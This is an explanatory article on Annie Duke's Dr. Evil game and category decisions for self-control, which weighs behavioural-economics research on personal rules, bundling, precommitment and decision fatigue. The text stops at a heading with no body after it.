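# Annie Duke's category decisions: settling a whole class of choices once

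## What are the Dr. Evil game and category decisions?

The Dr. Evil game and the category decision are two tools for people who know what they ought to do but keep failing to do it. Both come from Annie Duke's *How to Decide* (2020), a book of exercises on decision-making. The game helps a person find choices that look sensible one at a time but ruin a goal when they pile up. To avoid those choices, the person makes a category decision, settling in advance which options are open whenever that kind of choice comes up.

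Duke is an American writer and consultant who used to play poker professionally. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, puts her tournament winnings at over $4 million and dates her retirement from poker to 2012. She studied cognitive psychology at the University of Pennsylvania before turning professional and completed her doctorate there in 2023, according to *Why We Make Bad Decisions & How To Avoid Them* on her website.

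Both tools appear in chapter 8, "The Power of Negative Thinking", whose title reverses that of Norman Vincent Peale's 1952 bestseller *The Power of Positive Thinking*. Duke doesn't object to ambitious goals, but she told Knowledge at Wharton that she does object to imagining a clear road to them. She wants people to plan with the obstacles in view. A paper atlas shows every road as open, whereas the navigation app Waze shows closures, accidents and traffic while there is still time to take another route.

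### What the game builds on

The chapter starts from the behaviour gap, the difference between what people know they should do and what they decide when the moment comes. The financial planner Carl Richards used the phrase as the title of a 2012 book on money, which Duke lists among her references. Someone who has resolved to save money already knows that restaurant meals cost more than home cooking, so hearing it again will change little. In *The Power of Negative Thinking*, a Charles Schwab podcast episode on the same theme, Duke described a street fight in her head between her present self and her future self. She said people should favour the future self but mostly favour the present one.

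Duke's main tool for spotting trouble early is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A person picks a goal and a reasonable period for reaching it, then imagines that the period ended yesterday and the attempt failed. They list up to five reasons for the failure that lay in their own decisions and up to five outside their control, such as bad luck or other people's actions. In a team, each member writes a list alone before any discussion. Duke cites research in favour of imagining failure, and she says it helps to look back from it because people who look forward from today tend to assume that conditions will stay the same.

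A list of reasons changes nothing by itself. Duke's first question about it is whether the goal still makes sense. If the person keeps the goal, she recommends what she calls Ulysses contracts, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. These are a kind of precommitment, which means acting now to limit or influence one's own later choices. Duke describes three forms:

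- Preventing the bad action physically, as Ulysses did with the rope.
- Raising a barrier, so that the bad action is still possible but takes more effort. The effort also gives the person a moment to stop and think.
- Lowering a barrier, so that the good action takes less effort.

Someone who wants to use their phone less at night could lock it in a timed safe, log out of every app at ten o'clock, or leave a novel on the pillow.

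A Ulysses contract needs a target, though, and a premortem may miss some of the decisions that cause a goal to fail, because nobody would call them mistakes. The Dr. Evil game is for finding those decisions.

### How the game works

Dr. Evil is the villain of the *Austin Powers* films, and Duke reveals in her subheading that the player is the evil genius. The game has four steps.

1. Imagine a positive goal.
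2. Imagine that Dr. Evil controls your brain and is making you take decisions that guarantee failure.
3. Give every single one of those decisions a rationale good enough that neither you nor anyone else examining it would notice a problem.
4. Write the decisions down.

Without step 3, the list fills up with obvious sabotage. A student who wants to finish her degree writes "skip the final exam", which any friend would talk her out of. Step 3 forces Dr. Evil to be subtler. He has her skip one evening's reading because a cousin is in town, and another because she has a headache and would not have taken anything in. Both reasons are true, and a tutor who heard either one would accept it.

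Choices like these are Dr. Evil decisions, which are defensible once but defeat the goal when repeated. They get past the usual advice for poor self-control, which is to stop and ask whether this particular choice is a good idea, and perhaps to ask someone else as well. A choice only gets onto the list if it passes that check, so thinking more carefully about tonight's reading will tend to produce the same answer as last time. The harm comes from the total, which people rarely consider when making a single choice.

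Duke distinguishes the game from the premortem by the person's intention. In a premortem they meant to succeed and failed anyway, while in the game they imagine setting out to fail. The student's premortem might yield "I fell behind on the reading" and "I caught flu in exam week". The flu doesn't belong in the game, because Dr. Evil controls only her decisions. "I fell behind on the reading" is too general for him, since he would need to know which evenings she would skip it and with what excuse. So the game should produce smaller, more specific entries, each with the reasoning that will make it tempting. A premortem done very patiently might produce the same entries, and Duke presents the game as an addition to the premortem rather than a replacement.

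The game also addresses a different problem from tilt, the poker term for the heated state in which people follow a bad result with bad decisions. Duke deals with tilt in the same chapter by having people plan their reaction to setbacks ahead of time. Tilt obviously impairs a person's thinking, but someone can make Dr. Evil decisions while calm, rested and articulate about their reasons.

### The free donut

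Duke lays the groundwork in the previous chapter, where she explains which decisions people can safely make fast. One kind is the freeroll, in which the potential losses are insignificant but the potential gains are significant. Her example is applying to a dream college against long odds. If the application costs little, a rejection leaves the applicant about where they were. But in *Breaking Free from Analysis Paralysis*, the Kauffman Foundation's excerpt from that chapter, she adds a warning under the heading "A free donut is not a freeroll".

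In one of Duke's examples, someone who has resolved to eat better finds birthday donuts at work. One donut tastes good and does almost no harm, so it looks like a freeroll. But yesterday it was a slice of pizza, the night before it was a giant popcorn on a date that was going well, and last week it was a cheesecake after a breakup. Her other example is a lottery ticket, which costs a few dollars and could change a life, but is a steady loss for anyone who buys several every week. Duke advises asking "What's the worst that could happen?" and then examining what happens if one makes the same type of decision repeatedly.

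This is slightly at odds with the rest of the chapter, where repetition is a reason to relax. Duke points out that a dry piece of fish matters little because the diner can choose the chicken a few hours later. Both points hold, but for different choices. Choosing between fish and chicken is a matter of taste, and a poor pick tonight doesn't make tomorrow's meal any worse, whereas the harm from each donut adds to the harm from the ones before it. A person therefore needs to check whether the small harms add up.

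### Category decisions

Where they do, Duke recommends a category decision. The person identifies a class of poor choices that are hard to spot except in the aggregate, and decides in advance which options within that class they can and cannot choose. When a choice comes up later, they only have to decide whether it belongs to the class.

Duke writes that successful professional investors commonly use category decisions to stay within their circle of competence, meaning the investments they understand or have experience with. The investing blog 25iq, in *Lessons from Annie Duke, Author of Thinking in Bets* (2018), calls avoiding everything else the best and easiest way to lower a failure rate. When a deal in an unfamiliar field promises large returns, a clever investor can usually build a case that it will be a winner. An investor who says "I'm a seed investor", meaning one who backs companies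 at the earliest stage of funding, is less likely to start building that case. Duke's other, narrower example is an investor who buys only the assets of real estate investment trusts (companies that own property on behalf of shareholders) that are in restructuring or bankruptcy. Wharton Executive Education's *Annie Duke* lists her as a special partner at First Round Capital, a seed-stage venture fund.

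An investor who turns down a later-stage deal by saying "I'm a seed investor" does so without judging whether the deal is any good, and may miss an excellent one. This makes sense only if investors fool themselves about such deals often enough that turning them all down works better than judging each one, and Duke evidently thinks they do.

A category decision also makes sense only if the person can tell which side of the boundary a choice falls on. Lawyers call a boundary this clear a bright line. "I don't eat dessert" is close to one, although it's unclear whether fruit salad counts. "I'm cutting down on sugar" is much less clear, because any particular slice of cake is compatible with cutting down. The person still has to decide about each slice separately, and Dr. Evil can argue for every one.

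Andrew Clark's notes on the book, *How to decide*, include a milder response than a flat rule, which is to single out such choices for explicit deliberation. That might suit rare or expensive choices. It seems weak for small daily ones, which are on the list because each looks fine even after deliberation. The person would have to deliberate about the running total instead.

### A worked example

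Suppose a woman wants to save $3,000 in a year, or about $58 a week. On paper her salary covers it.

She begins with a premortem, imagining that it is the day after the year ended and the savings account is nearly empty. She blames two of her own decisions, never setting up a regular transfer and spending too much on food, and two things outside her control, a rent rise and a car repair. Some Ulysses contracts follow easily from this list. A fixed-term account stops her from dipping into what she has already saved. Deleting her card details from the delivery app raises a barrier to ordering food, and keeping the freezer full of chilli lowers the barrier to eating at home.

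"Too much on food" is still vague, so she plays the game. Her goal is the $3,000 (step 1). Dr. Evil takes over and wants the account empty by December (step 2). He can't make her spend the money on a watch, because she and everyone she knows would notice (step 3). So he has her order takeaway. On Monday she got home from work at nine. On Wednesday a friend who was having a hard time came round, and it would have been unkind to go off and cook. On Thursday there was nothing in the fridge, and she was going shopping on Friday anyway. Each order costs $25, less than 1% of the goal, and each has a good excuse. She writes down "takeaway on a weeknight, when there's a reason" (step 4).

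Then she works out that three $25 orders a week cost $3,900 a year, which is $900 more than she was trying to save. She should subtract the groceries she would have bought instead. At $5 a meal, 156 dinners at home cost $780, so the extra cost of takeaway is $3,120, still slightly more than her whole goal.

Her category decision is "I don't order takeaway on weeknights". She can still order it on weekends, and she no longer has to judge each weeknight whether she is tired enough to justify it. A flatmate could check the kitchen bin to see whether she had kept the rule. She does have to decide, preferably in advance, whether Friday counts as a weeknight.

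The rule depends entirely on her sticking to what she told herself in January, though. The bank will hold the money in the fixed-term account however she feels on the day, but she can still order from the delivery app at nine o'clock on Monday by retyping her card number, and her excuse will be as good as it was last week.

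## Why might one rule hold where separate choices fail?

In *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, the decision analysts Ronald Howard and Ali Abbas define a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources. A mental commitment allocates no resources, so someone who resolves to diet hasn't decided anything until they decline dessert. By this definition, the woman saving $3,000 didn't decide anything in January. She makes her real decision at nine o'clock on Monday, with the delivery app open, and another on Wednesday.

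Duke could give up the word "decision" and lose little, but the practical worry behind the objection is more serious. If she can break the rule without penalty, it isn't obvious why having made it should change what she does.

### Hard and soft commitment

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz drew attention to people who prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one as it comes near. Someone who foresees the switch can commit to the larger reward while they are still patient. In a 1974 experiment, the psychiatrist George Ainslie found that even pigeons do this. They chose the larger, later reward from a distance more often if that choice spared them from facing the smaller one up close.

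People are better than pigeons at getting round their own arrangements. Thomas Schelling, another economist, wrote about this as a reformed smoker, and *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) summarises his examples. Smokers destroy their cigarettes, then go to the shop for more. A smoker promises to pay her friends a fine if they catch her, then takes needless trips out of town alone so that she can smoke unseen. Schelling thought most addicts succeed only after several failures because they have to learn which loopholes to close.

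The fine and the saver's fixed-term account are hard commitments, meaning that something outside the person enforces them, such as a physical barrier, a fee or another person. A soft commitment relies only on the person's resolve or self-image, and a category decision is soft unless the person adds outside enforcement. Researchers call a self-imposed rule of this kind a personal rule. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, ask why a cab driver with a daily earnings target keeps working on a slow night, alone and exhausted, when he could go home. Researchers have offered several answers, and not all of them require the same thing of the rule.

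### Costs that look like exceptions

Separate choices fail partly because people leave some costs out of the total. Sussman and Alter (2012), in *The Exception Is the Rule*, asked students to predict a week's spending on ordinary items and on exceptional ones, such as replacing a broken TV. A week later, the students recalled spending an average of $81 on ordinary items, close to the $83 they had predicted, but $70 on exceptional items, for which they had predicted $39. Only 64 of the 287 students answered both surveys, and they reported their spending from memory, so the amounts are rough.

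The same thing happened with prices. In another of the studies, 275 people online named the most they would pay for each of four items. They named higher prices for exceptional items, such as champagne or an apple at an orchard, when each item appeared on its own page than when all four appeared together. The layout made no difference for wine and supermarket apples. Sussman and Alter think people see each unusual purchase as unique, so they feel free to splurge on it and forget that other unusual purchases will draw on the same money.

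As a remedy, they asked some participants to list occasions in the past year when they had given presents, and then to choose a birthday watch for a friend. These participants picked watches costing $37 on average, compared with $43 and $44 in two groups that had instead listed friends' birthdays or travel tickets. The small reminder lowered the average price by about 15%, although nobody was actually buying a watch.

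Sussman and Alter give dinner on a weeknight as an example of an ordinary expense, the kind people predict well. But the saver thinks of her orders as a late finish, a friend in trouble and an empty fridge, not as weeknight dinners. People can also overlook small routine costs because they don't bother to record them. Donors, for instance, may agree more readily to give $1 a day for a year than $365 at once.

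A category decision groups all these takeaway orders together before the saver starts making excuses for each one. This probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. She has already added up what she spends on takeaways in a year, and on Monday she may remember the total perfectly and still want noodles.

### Choosing for a whole series

Ainslie's theory of personal rules starts from how people value delayed rewards. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the standard formula:

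V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is what a reward is worth to the person now, A is its full amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. As the delay grows, V falls fast at first and then more slowly, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose k is 1 per day. Dessert is worth 10 when eaten, and abstaining is worth 25 three days later. Tonight dessert is worth more, because the discounted value of abstaining is 25 / (1 + 3) = 6.25. The table shows how the same choice on each of the next six evenings looks from tonight.

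| Evening | Dessert | Abstaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tonight | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| Tomorrow | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| In 2 days | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| In 3 days | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| In 4 days | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| In 5 days | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| **Total** | **24.5** | **24.9** |

Skipping dessert looks better than eating it when the evening is at least two days away, but not once the evening comes. Someone who chooses one evening at a time will therefore eat dessert every night while sincerely planning to skip it later in the week.

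Ainslie proposes that people can escape by bundling, or choosing once for the whole series. If the only options are dessert on all six evenings or on none, abstaining is worth more, by 24.9 to 24.5. With only five evenings, dessert is still worth more, by 22.8 to 22.1. The later evenings add only a little to the case for abstaining, so it takes several of them to outweigh the appeal of dessert tonight.

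This depends on the shape of the curve. Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, bundling identical choices never changes which option ranks higher. A reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. If f is the share that remains after one day, dessert n days from now is worth 10fⁿ today, and abstaining that day is worth 25fⁿ⁺³. Abstaining is therefore worth 2.5f³ times as much as dessert, whatever n is, so if dessert is worth more tonight, it is worth more on every evening and in total. With f at 0.63, for example, abstaining tonight is again worth about 6.25, compared with 10 for dessert, and over six evenings dessert is worth 25.3 and abstaining 15.8.

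Bundling can fail even for the hyperbolic discounter, because nothing forces her to choose all or none. She could eat dessert tonight and abstain starting tomorrow, which by the same arithmetic is worth 28.6, more than either bundle. Tomorrow she will find it just as attractive to put off abstaining for another day.

Bundling therefore works only if she believes that tonight's choice helps predict the later ones. The longer the series, the weaker this belief can be. Suppose she is sure that if she declines dessert tonight, she will decline it every time. Over six evenings, she would need to think that if she eats it tonight, there is at least a 91% chance she will eat it on all the others. Over thirty evenings, a chance of about 19% would be enough.

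### Lapses as evidence

Ainslie thinks people treat today's choice as a forecast of their later choices. Ainslie and colleagues describe a woman deciding whether to jog in the wind and rain. Staying in bed is plainly better for the next hour. But she wants to believe she will keep fit, and what she does this morning is her best evidence about next week. If she stays in bed, that belief weakens.

Bénabou and Tirole use imperfect memory to explain why people have to learn what they are like from their own behaviour. People are bad at recalling how intense a craving was, and they have a motive to flatter themselves about how they coped. They remember more reliably whether they gave in. So they judge their willpower by their record, and a lapse makes them think they have less of it.

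Their model has two periods. In the first, the person attempts something that takes willpower and, partway through, meets a craving. They can hold out or give in. Before the second period they look back, revise their opinion of their own willpower and decide whether restraint is worth attempting at all. A person with weak willpower, who would give in if only today mattered, will hold out when

c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλΔV

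On the left, c is the discomfort of resisting, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is strength of will. Weak will magnifies the discomfort. B − b is what the person gains later by holding out instead of giving in. The left side is therefore the amount by which the felt discomfort of resisting exceeds the later gain. On the right, ΔV is how much better the next period goes for someone who still trusts themselves, λ is the chance that they will remember a lapse, and δ discounts the future. If the right side were zero, the weak-willed person would always give in.

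A soft commitment can work this way because declining dessert tonight protects a reputation that the person will want tomorrow. This account predicts that people with more confidence in their willpower will find restraint easier, because they have more to lose. It also predicts that keeping a written record will help, because the record raises λ. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's remark that behaviour therapists regularly see impulsive behaviour fall when patients write it down.

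In the model, hard commitments have a drawback because someone who behaves well only under an outside constraint learns nothing about their own willpower. They may not trust themselves to try once the constraint is gone. The saver's fixed-term account protects her money but gives her no evidence that she can leave money alone.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, resisting is more uncomfortable on some days than on others, so giving in is sometimes reasonable. A rule that allows for hard days can survive if the person can tell afterwards whether a day really was hard, but it fails if they can explain away any lapse. They then either lose some self-control or resist even when giving in would be sensible. Ainslie also attributes this excessive resistance to personal rules. A rule like "no takeaway on weeknights unless I have a good reason" is vulnerable because the saver can always find a reason.

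### Does seeing the next choice help?

The theory predicts that people will resist more when they see a choice as one of a series. Kirby and Guastello tested this in 2001. They first used auctions to find a pair of payments for each participant such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger sum in six days, but reversed that preference when both payments were ten days further off. The experimenters then told participants that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time.

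Bénabou and Tirole report that 33% of participants switched to the larger, later payment just from hearing this. When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% switched, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. When a single choice settled the whole series, 84% switched.

The last figure is much the largest, and it comes from a hard commitment. Stein and Madden's experiment also involved a hard commitment. In it, 252 adults chose between hypothetical sums paid all at once or in three or nine instalments. They were willing to wait longer when the payments came in a series, and longest with nine, even though the total stayed the same. Each choice fixed all the instalments, so nobody could take the early money first and be patient afterwards.

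Ainslie and colleagues sharply criticize Kirby and Guastello's study. They object that the later choices never took place, although Bénabou and Tirole describe the announcement as truthful. They also point out that telling participants that today's choice predicts later ones reveals the hypothesis, and some participants may have chosen accordingly. The second objection seems more damaging, but it applies only to the 46%.

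Their own experiment used real money and 230 students. Some faced single choices between a smaller payment and a larger one 28 days later, while others faced two or three such choices side by side. The estimated share of choices that fitted exponential discounting, under which preferences don't reverse, rose from about 30% to 74% when the choices came in a series. This is evidence of greater consistency but not of greater patience, because the estimated discount rates didn't fall. The students also made all their choices in one sitting, so the experiment didn't test whether they would stick to a plan five weeks later with the money in reach.

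Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found the opposite of what bundling predicts. They offered students a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt. The cookie was chosen by 47.5% of those who knew of only one choice and 70% of those who expected the same choice the following week. The pattern also appeared with films, magazines and money. With money, 37% of people took 100 rupees now over 175 rupees in two weeks when the choice stood alone, but 65% did when they knew they would face it again a month later.

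Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people feel less guilty about indulging now because they expect to be good next time, as with a diet that starts tomorrow. In one test, 67% of participants predicted that they would pick a serious magazine the following week, but only 36% of a comparable group picked one when the week came. When the experimenters promised yogurt for the following week, 90% took a cookie that day, compared with 42.5% when the promise was another cookie.

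The two sets of results seem to differ in whether people think today's choice predicts the next one. Khan and Dhar tested this with Kirby and Guastello's instruction, which told people that they would probably choose next week as they had chosen today. In this version, 46.6% took the cookie when the choice stood alone, 90% when they expected to choose again next week, and 53% when they were also given the instruction. So the instruction removed the licence to indulge, but it left people no more restrained than if they had never heard about next week.

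The number of choices may matter as well. Kirby and Guastello's participants faced five choices, and Khan and Dhar's faced two. In the dessert example, two evenings aren't enough to favour abstaining even when one choice settles both. Khan and Dhar concede that the combined harm of two cookies may not strike people as significant. None of these experiments compared a short series with a long one while leaving people free to change their minds, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement the number of choices explains.

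The saver's rule has to cover tonight, and she has to regard tonight's order as a sign of what she will do on the other weeknights. Just noticing on Monday that Wednesday and Thursday are coming isn't enough, because thinking "I'll cook on Wednesday" may make it easier to order tonight. Being generally disciplined may not protect her. In the rupee experiment, the prospect of a second choice raised the share of people with high self-control scores who took the early money from 21% to 64%, while the more impulsive participants mostly took it either way.

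## What does the evidence show?

An ordinary web search turns up no study that tests the Dr. Evil game or category decisions under those names, although a scholarly database might hold one. The evidence has to come from related research, and the closest of it is about how people word a rule.

### "I don't" and "I can't"

The saver's rule is "I don't order takeaway on weeknights" rather than "I can't". Patrick and Hagtvedt (2012), in *"I Don't" versus "I Can't"*, tested whether this difference in wording matters. They expected "I don't" to express a settled attitude and make people feel in control, and "I can't" to draw attention to whatever was stopping them.

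In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates learned a strategy for eating healthily. Some practised telling themselves "I don't eat X" when an unhealthy snack tempted them, and others practised "I can't eat X". As they left after an unrelated study, each student could take a chocolate bar or a granola bar as a thank-you, and the experimenter secretly noted the choice. Among those who took one, 64% of the "don't" group chose granola, compared with 39% of the "can't" group. The researchers left out nine students who took neither, although refusing both is arguably the best result for someone resisting snacks. Counting them as successes would barely change the gap. The wording made no detectable difference to students who cared less about healthy eating.

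In two more experiments, people imagined a goal and rated the strategy from 1 to 9. The rating combined how effective the strategy seemed and how likely they were to use it. In one experiment, 179 adults imagined going to the gym with a friend for a year. In the other, 120 undergraduates imagined trying to lose weight.

| Imagined reason for the goal | "I don't" | "I can't" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gym, for one's own health | 5.98 | 4.79 |
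| Gym, for the friend's health | 4.60 | 5.81 |
| Diet, to feel good about oneself | 4.09 | 2.52 |
| Diet, to look good at a friend's wedding | 4.08 | 5.63 |

"I can't" did better when the reason lay outside the person. Patrick and Hagtvedt suggest that it then sounds like an obligation rather than an obstacle. If the saver wanted the $3,000 to help her sister, "I can't order takeaway" might suit her better. But people were rating an imaginary situation, so their answers show which phrase they found convincing, and that may not be the phrase that keeps them going to the gym.

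The field study seems closest to real life, but it was very small. Thirty working women who had signed up for a health seminar organised by the researchers agreed to try a strategy for up to ten days. Ten used "I don't", ten used "I can't", and ten were told to "just say no". Each day they got an email asking how it was going, and they could stop if the strategy wasn't working for them. Eight women in the "don't" group lasted all ten days, compared with one in the "can't" group and three in the "just say no" group.

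The groups were so small that a few people make a large difference. If two women in the "don't" group had dropped out and two more in the "just say no" group had carried on, those groups would have finished with six and five. The researchers measured how long the women kept reporting, not whether they ate better or exercised more. The emails asked about failures as well as successes, so a woman could apparently lapse every day and still count as having persisted. A much larger study that also measured what people did would be needed to make this result worth relying on.

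More basically, these experiments don't support category decisions because they don't show that having a rule is better than not having one. "I can't eat cake" is a rule too, and nobody in the snack experiment was told to judge each snack on its merits instead. The results may still help someone word a rule. Unlike the main experiments in Duke's bibliography, these did test soft commitments, since nobody checked or punished anyone.

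### Deadlines with a penalty

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) asked whether people would restrict their own choices to stop themselves procrastinating, and whether this would help. They began with 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had to write three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own deadlines, and a paper would lose 1% of its grade for each day it was late.

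A student with perfect self-control would have chosen the last day of the course for all three papers, since handing one in early earned nothing. Only 27% did. The students who set their own deadlines nevertheless got lower grades, averaging 85.7 compared with 88.8 in the other section. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't space their deadlines well enough. The gap shrank by more than half when they looked only at students who had spaced their deadlines roughly evenly.

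They followed this with a proofreading experiment. Sixty students received three nonsensical texts, each containing 100 planted errors, and earned 10 cents for every error they found, minus $1 for every day they were late. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, students who set their own deadlines came next, and students with a single deadline after three weeks found the fewest.

That result hasn't held up. Another team repeated the proofreading experiment and reported in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) that deadlines had a negligible effect on errors found, lateness and earnings. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, the team recruited 120 people, twice as many as the original, to have at least a 90% chance of detecting differences as large as the original ones. They also doubled the pay. All 60 original participants handed in all three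 texts, but only 54 of the 120 did this time, and the group with weekly deadlines handed in the fewest.

Of the 40 people who could set themselves binding deadlines, 37 set one for the first text. They were willing to risk a fine to make themselves work, but the deadlines don't seem to have helped them work any better.

The draft also describes some odd features of the original data. People who find many errors in one text will presumably find many in the next, because they are good at proofreading or trying hard. The correlations between the numbers of errors people found in different texts were all at least 0.82 in the replication, but ranged from −0.21 to 0.48 in the original data. About 90% of the replication's estimates of time spent on each text ended in 0 or 5, as expected when people guess, compared with only 21% of the original ones. These oddities make the replication look like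 the better guide, although changes in method might explain some of the difference in results, since the experiments were more than 20 years apart and the newer one took place on computers.

It didn't cover the classroom study, which would have been very hard to repeat. That study still gives some evidence that the timing of deadlines matters, although the researchers assigned whole sections of the course, not individual students, to each treatment.

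Even before the replication, this was weak evidence that an unenforced rule works, because people lost marks or money if they missed a deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch warned that deadlines people set privately might be less effective. A deadline also sets when a task must be finished, whereas a category decision rules out options, so someone who is bad at keeping deadlines could still be good at never eating dessert.

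### Putting a discount at risk

The better evidence for hard commitments comes from supermarkets. In *Healthier by Precommitment*, Schwartz, Mochon and colleagues (2014) worked with a South African programme that gave households 25% off healthy groceries. They offered some households the chance to risk this discount. Households that accepted would lose it in any of the next six months when they failed to raise the healthy share of their shopping at least 5 percentage points above its usual level. More than 6,500 households took part, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Laying Money on the Line Leads to Healthier Food Choices Over Time*.

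Households that accepted this offer could lose money but not gain any, so it was a bad deal for anyone who could simply decide to buy more vegetables. Yet 36% of households accepted, and the healthy share of their shopping rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points in each of the six months. Households that declined showed no such rise, and neither did a control group that only heard about the commitment as a hypothetical option.

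However, only one-third of committed households met their goal in any given month, according to *Schwartz et al. (2014), "Healthier By Precommitment"* (2015), a blog summary that quotes the paper. About one in six dropped out when given the chance after a month. So the typical committed household bought healthier food than before but still lost its discount. Whether that counts as success depends on how much the household needed the money.

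The effect also looks smaller when averaged over every household that received the offer. If the households that declined didn't change, a 3.5-point rise among the 36% that accepted comes to about 1.3 points overall. Some of the households that accepted were probably already keen to eat better, so comparing them with those that declined may exaggerate the penalty's effect.

The households in the control group considered a commitment, had nothing at stake, and didn't improve. This suggests that liking the idea of a commitment isn't enough. But nobody asked them to adopt a rule and try to keep it, so their results don't show that a sincere commitment without a penalty would fail. The goal was also a monthly total, so households still had to decide about each packet of biscuits. A rule such as "We don't buy biscuits" would have been a different sort of commitment, and the experiment didn't test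 one with or without a penalty.

Duke's bibliography does include some research on soft commitments, a 2006 meta-analysis by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran on if-then plans. These specify in advance what a person will do in a particular situation, such as "If I get home after eight, I'll heat up some chilli." Like the saver's rule, an if-then plan has no outside enforcement, but it specifies an action, while her rule only removes an option. Evidence for if-then plans would therefore support "on weeknights I eat from the freezer" more directly than "I don't order takeaway on weeknights". She may well need both, because she still has to eat something when she doesn't order takeaway.

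### Does imagining failure help?

The Dr. Evil game is an exercise in imagining failure, and Duke makes strong claims for such exercises. In *How to Decide*, she writes about a programme for people trying to lose at least fifty pounds. She says those who imagined how they might fail lost 26 pounds more on average than those who only pictured success, and credits the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen with the research. On the Charles Schwab podcast, she described the research as though it were an experiment, with half the dieters imagining success and the other half told to imagine things going badly.

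Oettingen and Wadden (1991), in *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, followed 25 obese women through a year of weekly group treatment. Before treatment, they measured how strongly each woman expected to reach her goal weight and what kinds of fantasies about her weight came to her spontaneously. Then they looked at which women lost more weight. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) later summarised the finding as a correlation. The more positively the women had fantasised about losing weight, the less they had lost after three months and after a year.

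So any difference in weight loss is between women who already differed when they arrived. Gloomy fantasies may have made some of them try harder. But a woman might also picture herself giving in at a party because she knows from experience that she struggles at parties, and that experience could be what helps her. If so, telling someone else to picture a party would help much less.

Duke's account also leaves out the women's expectations. Unlike positive fantasies, expecting to succeed was associated with losing more weight, and women who combined pessimistic expectations with positive fantasies did worst. This fits Duke's advice to combine ambitious goals with attention to obstacles, but it isn't evidence that doing the exercise takes off 26 pounds, and a study of 25 people is too small to give a precise figure.

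Duke also claims that people can come up with 30% more reasons why something might fail if they imagine looking back on the failure. In the book, she attributes this to "research", and on the podcast she attributed it to Gary Klein's work on premortems. The most likely source in her bibliography is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on how temporal perspective affects how people explain events.

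A premortem asks people to look back from an imagined future date, and it also tells them that the failure definitely happened. The certainty alone could produce more reasons, because people can answer "Might it fail?" with "Probably not," but they have to give an explanation when asked "Why did it fail?" To find out whether the date or the certainty matters, an experimenter would have to vary them separately, for instance by asking some people to explain a failure that is certain but still in the future.

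In the Dr. Evil game, the player treats failure as certain but looks forward to it from today. The game should help in the same way as a premortem if the benefit comes from certainty. If it comes from looking back, the player might do better to imagine that Dr. Evil has already won.

Listing more reasons doesn't necessarily produce better ones. A student who lists thirteen ways she could fail her degree instead of ten benefits only if at least one of the extra three would have caused her real trouble and she acts on it.

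### Do rules save willpower?

A popular argument for rules is that each decision uses up some willpower, so people who make fewer decisions have more left for the hard ones. Researchers call this supposed effect decision fatigue. Duke doesn't seem to base category decisions on it. Her website links to an article called *Decision Fatigue Is Real. Here's How to Beat It This Year*, but her advice there is about stalling, and she reminds people that they can undo many decisions later. In the book, she complains that small decisions take too long. She estimates that the average person spends 250 to 275 hours a year choosing what to eat, watch and wear. A rule that saves some of those hours could be worth having even if it saves no willpower.

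The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is a study of judges, who were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Critics have argued that the study overestimated the effect. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) criticize the research more broadly because most studies analyzed existing records without specifying beforehand what fatigue would look like. If tired doctors prescribe more, a researcher can count that as decision fatigue, but could probably have explained fewer prescriptions just as easily.

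To avoid this, they fixed their predictions and methods before seeing the data, which covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. On these calls, 174 nurses rated how urgently each patient needed care. In the afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same pool as nurses who had just arrived. The nurses finishing their shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had worked an average of 0.6 hours and handled about four.

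If making decisions wears people out, the tired nurses should have relied more on their usual rating for that type of complaint, or rated calls as more urgent to be safe. Neither happened to any meaningful extent. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after one, and again found no sign of fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely assuming fatigue had no effect as assuming it had the predicted effect.

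Andersson and colleagues could easily have mistaken their data for evidence of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight, but people who ring a medical advice line at midnight probably have more urgent problems.

Other large studies do report an effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The analysts' accuracy fell when they issued many forecasts in a day. Fatigue may explain this, but analysts with many forecasts also have less time for each one. The comparison between the nurses' shifts is more convincing because both groups did the same work at the same time of day.

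The nurse study has limits. The researchers judged tiredness from the nurses' hours and didn't ask how tired they felt, and the nurses had software to guide them through each call. Assessing a stranger's chest pain is also a very different task from resisting noodles. The saver may well find it harder to cook at nine on a Monday night than at noon on a Saturday, since she is hungry and wants to sit down. Her rule won't change that, and going by the nurse study, also making a rule about what to wear to work probably won't make cooking any easier.

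## When does a strict rule do harm, and how should it be drawn?

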